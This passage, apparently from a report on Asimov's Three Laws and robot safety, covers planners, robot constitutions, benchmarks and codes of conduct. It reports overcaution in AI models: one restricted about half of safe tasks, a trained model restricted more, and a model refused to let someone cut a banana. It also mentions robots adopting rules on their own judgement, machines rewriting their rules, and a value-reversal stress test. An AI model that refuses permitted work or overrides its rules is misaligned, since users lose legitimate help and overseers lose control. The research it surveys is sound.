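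The Second Law makes Speedy approach the pool, as ordered, but the Third Law makes it retreat because something there could damage it. Normally the order would take priority. But the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot was expensive, and the man had weakened the order by giving it casually.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls the robot forward with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 12 divided by the distance in hundreds of metres. At 600 metres the push is 2, so the robot advances. At 200 metres it is 6, so the robot retreats. The two balance at 300 metres, where the robot circles. If the danger doubled, the robot would circle at 600 metres instead, and something like this happens when the men put acid in Speedy's path. One of them finally walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy breaks off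 to rescue him because the First Law is far stronger than the other two.

As worded, the laws could not cause this trap, because an order always outranks self-protection. The fictional engineers caused it by giving the laws strengths that could cancel each other out. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight to the pool, where the danger might have destroyed it before it could bring anything back. Even when a rule is clear, then, engineers still have to decide how to build it into the robot, and those decisions determine what the robot does.

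Clarke points out that a single law can also cause deadlock, for example when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Asimov's later robots choose at random in such cases, which is a reasonable way to break the deadlock.

### Why people took the laws seriously

Asimov was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators, and wrote about "machines designed by engineers" instead. Engineers liked this approach. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to reading Asimov's collection *I, Robot* as a teenager. He had probably read the stories in magazines, since the book came out in 1950, when he was about 25. Singer (2009) writes in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that the company iRobot took its name from the same book.

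The Three Laws were short, memorable and apparently complete. Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, reported that people who learned about machine ethics often said Asimov had already supplied the ideal rules. Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, said that journalists and policymakers still frequently gave this answer. The Three Laws were the best-known example of rules for robots when governments began to consider their own, such as the charter of robot ethics that South Korea announced in 2007.

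Real robots did not contain Asimov's Three Laws. A researcher at the University of Memphis e-mailed several specialists to ask whether future robots could contain them, and published the replies in *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California answered that all roboticists knew the laws but did not take them seriously enough to put them in a textbook. She added that the laws' overall goals were a priority for any robot that dealt with people.

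### What counts as harm

Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments that tested whether the laws worked as a design. Many of the failures he found come from the laws' wording. If harm includes hurt feelings, a robot may have to lie to avoid causing it, as a mind-reading robot does in "Liar!", with miserable results. The laws also depend on how a robot interprets "human being". Singer mentions a story in which robots have learned to recognise only one group of people as human, so they commit genocide without breaking any of the Three Laws.

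The First Law also fails when a robot has to compare harms. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Taken literally, the law forbids both grabbing her and standing still. The robot has to judge which is worse, but the law gives no method for doing so. It also doesn't cover situations in which a terrorist threatens many lives, or a man threatens to kill himself unless the robot hurts somebody else.

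A robot can also cause harm without knowing it. In one story, a murderer has one robot put a chemical in a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither robot knows enough to refuse.

The ban on harmful inaction causes trouble whether engineers include it or not. In another story, robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials order some robots built without that part of the First Law. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

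Clarke tried to fill the gaps in Asimov's laws and ended up with seven laws, including one against helping to build robots that are not subject to the laws. He expected the extra complexity to create new problems. He concluded that it "is not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

This claim goes further than his evidence supports. Asimov needed plots, so he chose situations in which the laws would fail. The stories therefore show that failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Fences and interlocks also fail in some cases, but they are still worth having.

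Clarke's narrower point is sound, because "do not harm" is too vague for an engineer to build or test. Robot standards made progress by replacing it with measurable limits, such as the 65 newtons of force that ISO/TS 15066 allows on a clamped face. That limit is useful when an arm might trap a worker, but it doesn't address harm from poisoned milk or a robot's failure to rescue someone.

### A program that checks its plans for harm

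In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of the First Law into working logic. In one example, the owner of a "softbot", a robot made only of software, tells it to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

They started from an ordinary planning program. Such a program has a description of the starting situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added conditions that the plan must not upset, which they wrote as dont-disturb(C). If W₀ is the starting situation and Wⱼ is the situation after action number j, the plan is safe when, for every action and every object that C covers:

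if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

These constraints forbid only new damage. If a private file is already open to everyone at the start, for example, the program need not protect it. The constraints can therefore never contradict each other, because a program that does nothing satisfies all of them.

To protect the files, the owner could require that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. The check then works like this:

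1. The program considers deleting a file called paper.tex to free some space.
2. It compares the effect of deletion with the constraint, and works out that deletion would violate it unless the file is on tape.
3. It looks for a way to remove the conflict. It can "disavow" the effect if this was already true at the start, but paper.tex still exists. It can "confront" an effect that happens only under certain conditions by preventing those conditions, but deletion always removes the file.
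4. Two options remain. The program can "evade" the problem by copying the file to tape, or "refuse" to delete it and look for another way to free space.

If no safe plan exists, the program does not carry out the order, as under Asimov's ranking. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint for tidiness, restore(C). The program may violate condition C while it works but should restore it by the end, for example by recompressing files after searching them. An order outranks this constraint, so the program can leave C unrestored if the task requires it.

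Each check is quick. The time it takes grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. Finding a plan that passes can take much longer, and in some cases the search never ends.

The method did not cover harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni suggested extending the constraints to other people's actions, but expected users to find such a program extremely annoying. It might also neglect its work to look for dangers it could prevent. The method also did not limit the use of resources. A program making an omelette has to break some eggs, but it might have to examine every possible plan to find the one that broke the fewest.

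A bigger limitation was that the program needed complete and correct information, a world that nothing else changed while it worked, and actions that always had exactly the predicted effects. A softbot alone on one computer nearly meets these conditions, but a robot in a kitchen with a toddler does not. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and called their paper "a call to arms". They had shown that a program could obey an exact version of "do not harm" if someone first listed what counted as harm.

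### Seeing people and understanding orders

To follow the First Law, a physical robot also has to notice that a person is there. Robin Murphy and David Woods argued in 2009 that robots could not do this reliably enough. Commercial systems still had trouble recognising the face of somebody standing in a fixed position, and many robots that supposedly recognised people were detecting heat or movement. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a blog post from the rescue-robotics centre CRASAR, Murphy recalled a researcher telling the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was simply avoiding sources of heat.

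Robots had difficulty understanding orders too. Computers could turn speech into text with some consistency and handle narrow, well-structured tasks, but they could not follow an open-ended conversation. People also give instructions through gestures and tone of voice.

Several researchers in the Memphis survey gave similar reasons. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College thought recognising a person was the easiest part, since the robot would also have to understand harm and intentions and then predict the results of its own actions. Singer quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws were in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?"

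These were good reasons not to rely on the Three Laws in 2009, but a robot can avoid some ways of hurting people without understanding them. David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon told the Memphis researcher that a robot could never be certain an action was harmless but should still look before it moved. Factory light curtains already did this in a crude way.

### Who would pay for a harmless robot

Even if engineers could build the laws into a robot, customers might not want them. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that businesses were notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards, citing the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. He also pointed out that the armed forces paid for much of the research and wanted ways to harm people on the other side.

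Singer extended this to all three laws. An army arms a drone so that it can hurt people, which breaks the First Law. The Second Law would require robots to obey anyone, including the enemy, which an army does not want. And an army often sends a robot on a mission because the robot is expendable, so the self-preservation that the Third Law requires would defeat the purpose.

Sawyer's claim about business is too sweeping. Robot manufacturers and car companies helped write the American factory standard, R15.06, and liability gave them a financial reason to prevent injuries. He was right that industries had not accepted an absolute ban on causing harm, and R15.06 doesn't contain one.

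The military argument is decisive for armed robots, because they would need rules that permit some attacks. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software with such rules, which would check an attack against the laws of war. But most of the army's ground robots were bomb-disposal machines like the PackBot, which were used to protect people, and household robots far outnumbered military ones. Singer's objection to the Second Law applies more widely, since the owner of a household robot would not want it to obey a burglar who told it to open the door.

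### Whether the laws are fair to robots

Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, objected to the laws on moral grounds, using Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Its hero, a robot called Andrew, wins his freedom in court and wants people to accept him as human. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to take himself apart, and a passing friend saves him. The Second Law compels him to obey the bullies, and the First Law stops him from defending himself if he might hurt them.

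Anderson reviewed the qualities that philosophers have thought a being needs for moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. They include the ability to suffer, self-awareness and the ability to want one's freedom. Andrew appears to have most or all of them, so it is wrong to enslave him, as the laws do. Anderson conceded that it would be very hard to establish whether a real robot had these qualities.

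Her second argument applies whether or not robots have moral standing. Immanuel Kant thought that animals had none, but that people should still treat them well because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson applied this to robots that look or behave like people. If the laws let bullies abuse such a robot, the bullies may go on to abuse human beings, so the laws are unsatisfactory.

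The first argument is convincing about Andrew, but the robots of the period were nothing like him. The second depends on the claim that abusing robots makes people crueller, which Anderson supports with Kant's authority and a scene from a story rather than evidence. It also weakens as robots resemble people less, so it has little force for a welding arm. Even if the claim is true, a government could ban the abuse of robots without changing the laws robots must obey. Neither argument gives a reason to think that the Three Laws would fail to protect people.

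### Machines that might rewrite their rules

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit organisation founded in 2000, worried about machines much more capable than any that existed. In July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, it launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe". *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) called the film's constraints "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI. An earlier announcement, reproduced in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), presented the campaign as continuing Asimov's own habit of finding flaws in the laws.

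*Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) summarises a 2004 essay by Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director. Anissimov argued that writing down a rule does not produce a mind that believes in or follows it. A robot that did not understand the reason for a rule might misapply it in a complicated situation, and one that could reprogram itself might change the rule in unexpected ways. Instead, he wanted researchers to create "friendly AI" that loved humanity.

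Asimov had imagined much the same danger. In the 1985 novel that introduced the Zeroth Law, two robots realise that people can alter the laws by changing the definitions in a robot's programming, and wonder whether robots could alter them too. They then adopt the Zeroth Law on their own judgement.

In 2004 this was speculation about distant machines, since robots of the time, such as the Roomba, could not revise their own principles. The institute was also promoting its own research, and nobody knew how to build a machine that loved humanity. But the gap between stating a rule and getting a machine to follow it was a real problem, and twenty years later researchers could measure it.

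### The laws as ordinary safety engineering

In 2006, Hirochika Inoue defended the laws by comparing them to appliance design. According to *Legal problems* (2026), a blog post that reproduces his comments in altered wording, his examples were toasters, lawnmowers and phones, and he added that people still manage to hurt themselves with these products. Asimov took a similar view in a 1980 essay, quoted by Brown, where he wrote that a robot "should be engineered to meet certain safety standards" like any other machine.

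The comparison with appliances fits much of the Three Laws. A guard keeps a machine from injuring people. A pendant makes a robot arm obey its programmer, and an emergency stop overrides whatever the arm was doing. The Roomba's stair sensors protect the robot itself. But an appliance is not defective if it fails to rescue someone, so Inoue's defence leaves out the ban on harmful inaction, which caused many of the difficulties in the stories.

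Despite his verdict on rules inside robots, Clarke thought the laws could guide the people who design, test and maintain robots. He noticed that the laws protect everyone equally and give the owner no special status, whereas companies usually design a system for its buyer. A designer who used the laws as a checklist would at least have to think about bystanders. The checklist could prompt an engineer to put a light curtain in front of a robot arm, but the engineer would still need R15.06 to work out how far from the arm to put it.

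### Robot constitutions

Developers can now steer a robot with rules in ordinary language, as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They quote Wilson's complaint, now out of date, that nobody could program rules written in English. They call such a list of rules a constitution. The developer places it at the start of an AI model's input text. The model then gets an image of the scene, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also name the violated rule and suggest a safer action.

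Sermanet and colleagues had AI models write most of the constitutions. They began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, many taken by robots. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was that a robot should never point a running chainsaw at a living being. Further steps merged thousands of rules into shorter lists.

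In another procedure, a model generated a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, then amended the rule to deal with it. For the First Law, it described a case in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, and changed the rule to allow the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers tested the constitutions on a set of questions that they named the ASIMOV benchmark. The score is the percentage of yes-or-no judgements that match those of human raters. In a second, hostile setting, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to stick strictly to its constitution. This shows how much of the safety comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own sense of right and wrong. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

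| Constitution | Ordinary setting | Hostile setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the ordinary setting, the Three Laws improved the score by only 1.5 percentage points. Even this comparison is uncertain, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. On the part of the benchmark based on hospital injury reports, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 percent and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6 to 92.0 percent. That part had only 163 human labels, so these differences amount to a few answers. The laws evidently added little to the models' existing ability to recognize injury risks.

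The hostile setting gives some experimental support to Clarke's objection about meaning. "Harm" is so general that the model has to supply its own interpretation, and when the researchers reversed the model's values, the score with the Three Laws fell by 20 points. The score with the best generated constitution fell by only about 7, probably because specific rules leave less to interpret. But that constitution is about 298,000 characters long, compared with 370 for the Three Laws, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for anyone to check. Clarke had predicted that realistic rules would lose the simplicity that made Asimov's attractive. Amendments improved several other constitutions, but every amended version of the Three Laws had a lower average score than Asimov's original.

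Long constitutions still produced odd decisions. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that a perfect constitution does not exist and that a robot also needs common sense. They intended their constitutions for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

A model with a constitution can deal with hazards that nobody listed in advance, which Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner could not. But the model's judgement is only usually right, whereas the planner would never delete an unprotected file if their assumptions held.

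Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check each command before the robot carried it out, but they did not build the complete system. The safety brain resembles the separate stop circuit of a factory robot, but a stop circuit is much simpler than the machine it controls, while the safety brain would be another large AI model that could make similar mistakes.

### Tests on newer models

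Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used a second version of the benchmark to test the leading models of September 2025. Given a written description of a scene, the three best models identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. All the model families did worse on video, and the gap was 40 percent for GPT-5.

Jindal and colleagues also gave the models physical limits, such as the maximum weight a robot could lift, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They could read the limits, which were clear, but had trouble applying them to what was in the picture.

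By 2026 researchers were testing whether a robot could respond properly to a danger as well as spot one. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell that an ordinary instruction has become unsafe in a particular scene. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests how a model responds, using 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. The model must choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or taking precautions. In tasks that unfold over several images, it can also recover from a mistake or call a person. To get full marks, it must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

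Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results of the sixteen existing models tested, but it was completely right on only 56.1 percent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of the longer ones. It never agreed to pursue a harmful goal, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2 percent of the safe single-image tasks. In Asimov's terms, it followed the First Law much better than the Second. A robot that needlessly restricts half of its safe tasks is unlikely to injure anyone, but its owner may switch the safeguard off, as factory workers did with inconvenient gates.

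Some of these errors are debatable. When three more experts labelled a sample of the tasks, their majority answer differed from the official one in 6 to 8 percent of cases. The scenes were also computer-generated, and no robot moved.

Smaller models designed for robots did far worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of RoboBrain 2.0 accepted 24.8 percent of the harmful goals in single images and 83.5 percent in the longer tasks. This matters because robots typically need fast models that run on the machine itself, as Jindal and colleagues point out. Extra training helped with obvious dangers. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on their own safety examples, it stopped accepting harmful goals altogether. But in the longer tasks, it restricted 71.9 percent of the safe situations, up from 47.4 percent before training.

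The 2009 objections about robots' perception and language have therefore become much weaker, but they are not obsolete. A robot can now take an order in plain English, recognise a child and explain why a knife is dangerous. It still cannot do all this reliably enough for these abilities to replace a fence or a limit on force.

### Making the robot responsible

Murphy and Woods thought the biggest problem with the First Law was that it made the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it, and they expect that person to explain what happened. Even a robot that recognises faces well cannot take part in this process.

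The generated constitutions list what "I", the robot, should or should not do, but even with better AI, an injured person would still have to seek compensation from the company that chose the rules and sold the machine. Singer similarly wanted more attention to the ethics of the people behind the machines, and asked where a young roboticist could find a code on what to build and what not to build. Murphy and Woods proposed three replacement laws, the first of which applies to the humans who deploy a robot.

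## Codes of conduct for people who build and deploy robots

A code of conduct gives duties to the people who design, sell and use robots, so it does not depend on a robot understanding what harm is. Between 2006 and 2011, researchers and governments in Europe, Asia and the United States proposed several such codes. Many were based on Asimov's Three Laws, rewritten as rules for people.

### Murphy and Woods's replacement laws

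Robin Murphy and David Woods published their three laws of "responsible robotics" in the summer of 2009:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and does not break the first two laws.

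Only the first is worded as a duty for people. The other two describe the robot, but in practice they are specifications for its designer.

Murphy and Woods attached several practical measures to the first law. They said robots should carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, to help engineers investigate accidents and fix faults. A robot that loses its radio signal or satellite positioning should respond safely, such as by returning to its starting point or stopping. They did not accept unpredictability as an excuse, because designers know that reception will fail even if nobody can predict exactly where. They also wanted a written safety plan and checklists for emergencies, which could be short. As a test, they suggested developers imagine what a group of expert engineers would write about their robot after an accident.

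Murphy blamed part of the problem on the habits of the software industry, where mistakes had less serious legal consequences. In *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, Hsu reported that Murphy was seeing roboticists who had never manufactured anything physical and "don't realize that they're responsible". Murphy and Woods preferred NASA's methods, in which controllers give a space probe more freedom when the risk is low and less when something unusual happens.

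The second law replaces Asimov's rule that a robot must obey everyone. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) explains that the robot would accept an appropriate set of orders from a limited number of people. It might ignore a hacker, or ask an employee to have a superior confirm an order. A household robot would refuse a burglar's order to open the door, provided it could tell who was speaking. In many workplaces, a badge or password would have been enough to identify the speaker.

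The third law was partly a response to remote-controlled robots. Their operators see the scene through a camera, often with a delay, and may be tired or under stress. Software that stops a robot from driving into obstacles had existed since the 1960s, but it needs extra sensors. Murphy and Woods thought customers wouldn't pay for these because they were too confident that nothing would go wrong. Woods gave the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to. Smooth handover of control to a person matters because someone who takes over suddenly may not know what the robot was doing. In some emergencies the robot should keep control, because a person would react too slowly.

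The first law's weakness is that it relies on standards set by others. In 2009 there was no international safety standard written for household robots, and ISO 13482 appeared only in 2014. The law also provides for no inspector or penalty. Murphy and Woods offered their laws to stimulate debate and guide research, so these gaps limit what the laws could do but are hardly mistakes.

### A delivery robot that loses its radio link

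Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. It uses the wireless network to receive orders, call lifts and open fire doors. The network fails when the robot is halfway along a corridor.

Under the first law, the hospital should do most of the work before the robot loses its connection. It should test the route for places with poor reception, decide what the robot will do there, and write down who will fetch it. The robot should record its position, speed, sensor readings and last message, so that engineers can later tell whether the network or the robot was at fault.

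When a robot loses its link, neither stopping nor returning to the pharmacy is always safe. If it stops in a doorway, it could block an emergency team, and if it tries to return, it may meet a fire door it can no longer open. A better response, based on the third law, would be to keep avoiding people with its own sensors, move to the nearest waiting place on its stored map and stop there. The robot needs those sensors in any case, because if its software waits 5 seconds before treating the link as lost, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 4 metres before it responds.

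While the robot waits, the second law determines what each person can do with it. A nurse with a badge can open the medicine drawer, or switch off the motors and push the robot away. A visitor can ask it to move aside but cannot open the drawer. Anyone can press the emergency stop. Handing control back to the robot needs as much care. If the robot sets off as soon as the network returns, it could run into the nurse who is pushing it, much as the forklift in Washington State restarted when a worker cleared the obstruction.

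The three laws are useful here as a list of decisions to make, but they do not specify how long the robot should wait or how fast it may move near a patient with a walking frame. To decide those, the hospital needs a risk assessment and the manufacturer needs measurements.

### The European, Japanese, South Korean and British codes

Four other codes from the same years had more authors or official backing.

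| Code | Written by | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European roadmap, 2006 | More than 50 researchers | Discussion document | Remained a guide to further study |
| Japanese guidelines, 2007 | Industry ministry | Official guidance | Standards later covered similar ground |
| South Korean charter, planned for 2007 | Team of 12 for the government | Draft | Missed its deadline, with no known adoption |
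| British principles, 2010–11 | 14 academics and other experts | Published by a research council | Used in a voluntary British standard |

The European document, *Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), came out of almost a week of discussions in Genoa. It addresses the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users and looks only about ten years ahead, so it barely touches on robot consciousness or robots' rights. It lists principles such as human dignity, privacy and informed consent, and recommends precaution where an activity threatens health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established the cause. Veruggio acknowledged that it could not be a declaration of principles, because the participants were not an official committee with the authority to issue one. It therefore gave engineers nothing definite to comply with. In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio later welcomed the Korean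 and Japanese plans but thought a charter should contain answers, while researchers were still identifying the questions.

Japan's guidelines were much closer to engineering. The Japan Times' *Robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006) reported that the industry ministry would require manufacturers of nursing, security and cleaning robots to fit enough sensors to reduce collisions, use soft and light materials, and add emergency shut-off buttons. According to *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), the draft used the ordinary engineering definition of risk and called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to write stricter measures. The ministry published the final guidelines in July 2007. An inspector can easily check for a shut-off button, but to check whether a robot is "soft" and "light" they need numerical limits like those ISO later gave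 for collisions with factory robots.

South Korea had the most ambitious plan. In March 2007 its industry ministry promised to finish a Robot Ethics Charter that year, covering users as well as developers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). An AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said the drafting team wanted people to keep control of robots, protect the data robots collected and prevent illegal use. The team also wanted every robot to be identifiable and traceable. It left military robots to separate rules.

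The government missed its deadline. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) then gave the charter a legal basis, defining it as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots. But the Act provided only that the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter, so the government broke no law by not doing so. In *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017), a study of how the law should respond to artificial intelligence, the Korean software policy institute SPRi concluded that the project had failed because officials dominated it, undervalued experts, and did not get engineers, social scientists and policymakers to work together. There is no record of the government adopting the charter since. The Act still contained its article on the charter in October 2025, and a Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) decree still provided for an advisory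 committee on robot ethics.

The British principles came from a meeting in September 2010 of people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. One of them was Blay Whitby, who had complained in 2006 that too little was being done to protect the public. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted the five rules:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
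2. People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that ensure safety and security.
4. Designers should not use a robot's apparent feelings to exploit vulnerable users, and its machine nature should be clear.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

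The commentary makes some of these rules more specific. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a device that gives electric shocks to thieves. Under the fourth rule, a company should not tell the owner of a toy companion that the robot has needs that cost money to satisfy. For the fifth, the group preferred the British system for cars, which have a registered keeper, to the one for dogs and cats, whose owners did not have to register. A register might cover every robot, or only those that move around outside the home or in places such as hospitals.

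A register would have helped someone hit by an unattended delivery robot find out whom to claim against. It would not have helped them prove that the robot was defective or that anyone had been careless, and many of the product liability cases failed for lack of that proof.

### Whether voluntary codes worked

None of these documents was binding on manufacturers by itself, and none set a penalty for ignoring it. Boden and colleagues wrote that their principles were not "hard-and-fast laws". The British research council that published the principles also funded robotics research and could have made them a condition of its grants, but they contain no such condition. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, wrote that she would love to see them become law but had not found out how this could happen.

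The council had motives besides preventing injuries. Bryson recalled that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted to draw media attention to the safety of robotics. One of the group's additional messages committed researchers to contacting journalists about inaccurate stories. These motives don't make the five rules wrong, but the rules could reassure the public without making any robot safer.

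The British principles had their clearest effect on BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to the ethical design of robots, which incorporated them. Bryson noted that the guide lists deception, and treating machines as if they were human, among its hazards. A designer who follows it has to consider whether a lonely user might misunderstand what a companion robot is. But BS 8611 is voluntary too, and nobody appears to have documented a robot whose design changed because of any of the four codes. Japan's guidelines are the most likely to have changed a design, because they named parts and materials, but a sensible manufacturer might have fitted a stop button anyway.

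Research on another profession, software development, gives little reason to expect that a code of conduct will change behaviour. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers short ethical dilemmas about software. Telling participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing society, made no measurable difference to their choices. The decisions were hypothetical, so the result does not rule out an effect where an employer or professional body enforces the code.

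Critics disagreed about whether codes required too little or too much. Min Young-Gi, of a South Korean manufacturers' association, told AFP that the industry needed "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". A student interviewed for Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007) worried that a code would restrict research before anyone had built advanced robots. Min's objection was better founded, because a charter without penalties could hardly stop research but could take up years of officials' time without giving manufacturers guidance on what to build.

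The British rules drew academic criticism as well. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that they overlapped and were probably insufficient. The second and fifth do overlap, since both assume that a person is always responsible. The philosopher Paula Boddington argued in *EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the principles tried to fit robots into existing law and ethics, which might themselves need to develop. This criticism was more serious, because if the law cannot fairly assign responsibility for a machine that learns, telling designers to comply with the law does not solve the problem. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, thought the group had failed to produce lasting principles because it did not adequately understand what it means to be human, an objection that has less to do with preventing injuries.

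Supporters replied that professional norms come before law and help to shape it. Bryson argued that much policy is not in any statute, and that the principles counted as policy because a substantial part of the field had agreed on them. In 2017, SPRi thought it was too early to regulate artificial intelligence by statute, and proposed about 20 guidelines without legal force. It recommended national and institutional ethics committees to make up for the lack of legal force. It also expected a code to benefit engineers, because a profession the public trusts gets more freedom.

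In robotics, law has followed a professional norm. According to Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015), in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*, Japan amended its workplace regulations in December 2013 to permit collaborative operation, which the ISO standard for industrial robots already permitted. But that standard was technical and detailed, so a regulator could adopt its conditions with little further work, which is not true of a principle such as respect for human dignity.

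The idea that safety depends on whoever deploys a robot also appears in standards. JSA's *Requirements for safety management system of robot service using service robots* (2019) is a Japanese standard for organisations that operate robots around people. It requires them to manage the risks that remain after the manufacturer has done its part, and to communicate with the manufacturer about those risks. In the delivery robot example, the manufacturer would have to tell the hospital how the robot behaves without a network. The standard resembles Murphy and Woods's first law, though there is no evidence that they inspired it.

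Governments have continued to write broad codes. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI that Bryson considers essentially the five British principles with improvements. They have far wider support, including from China through the G20, but they are not binding either. In August 2026 South Korea announced national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) said these lacked legal force and specific standards, much as Min had said of the robot charter 19 years earlier. The government promised to provide case-based guidance and checklists later.

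### Proposals that became binding

Several of the practical proposals became law, mostly for cars and drones. California's 2012 law on driverless cars required a system that saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have event data recorders, which save information such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. The United States specified what such recorders must save but let manufacturers decide whether to fit them.

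United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021 for cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision, also covers handover. The car must record when the automated system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. These rules let officials test for Murphy and Woods's "smooth transfer of control", although 10 seconds may not be enough for a driver who has been watching a film.

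The European Union also requires most new consumer drones above the lightest class to have a predictable way to regain a lost radio link or end the flight with less danger to others. Britain has required the operators of most drones to register since November 2019, much as the 2010 group had suggested for robots in general. In 2016, Bryson pointed to drone licensing as a response to the problem the group had predicted.

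The rule against deceptive robots has a partial equivalent in the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a toy that pressured a confused owner into spending a ruinous amount, but probably not one that only encouraged the owner to feel needed.

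The codes did not necessarily lead to these laws. Aircraft carried flight recorders decades before Murphy and Woods recommended them for robots, and car registration was older still. Legislators also had accidents and industry lobbying to consider.

South Korea later made binding rules for robots in the same Act that had provided for the charter. An amendment that took effect on 17 November 2023 set operating conditions for outdoor robots that do work such as delivery and surveillance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act*. The version of the Act in Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) provides for safety certification of these robots, allows the authorities to revoke it, and requires insurance.

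## Rules for armed robots

The British and South Korean codes left the use of robots in war largely to other rules, most of which predate the robots. The laws of war, which are international rules on whom or what armed forces may attack and how, apply to a machine gun whether a soldier or a robot carries it. These laws cannot prevent all harm, because the gun is meant to kill, but they restrict attacks to lawful targets and allow courts to punish people who violate them.

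### How the checks applied to SWORDS

Three SWORDS robots armed with machine guns reached Iraq in 2007. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, quotes an Army statement that a division used them for surveillance and guard duty. Suppose one is guarding the gate of a base. On the operator's screen, a man walks towards the gate with something long under his arm, and several people follow him.

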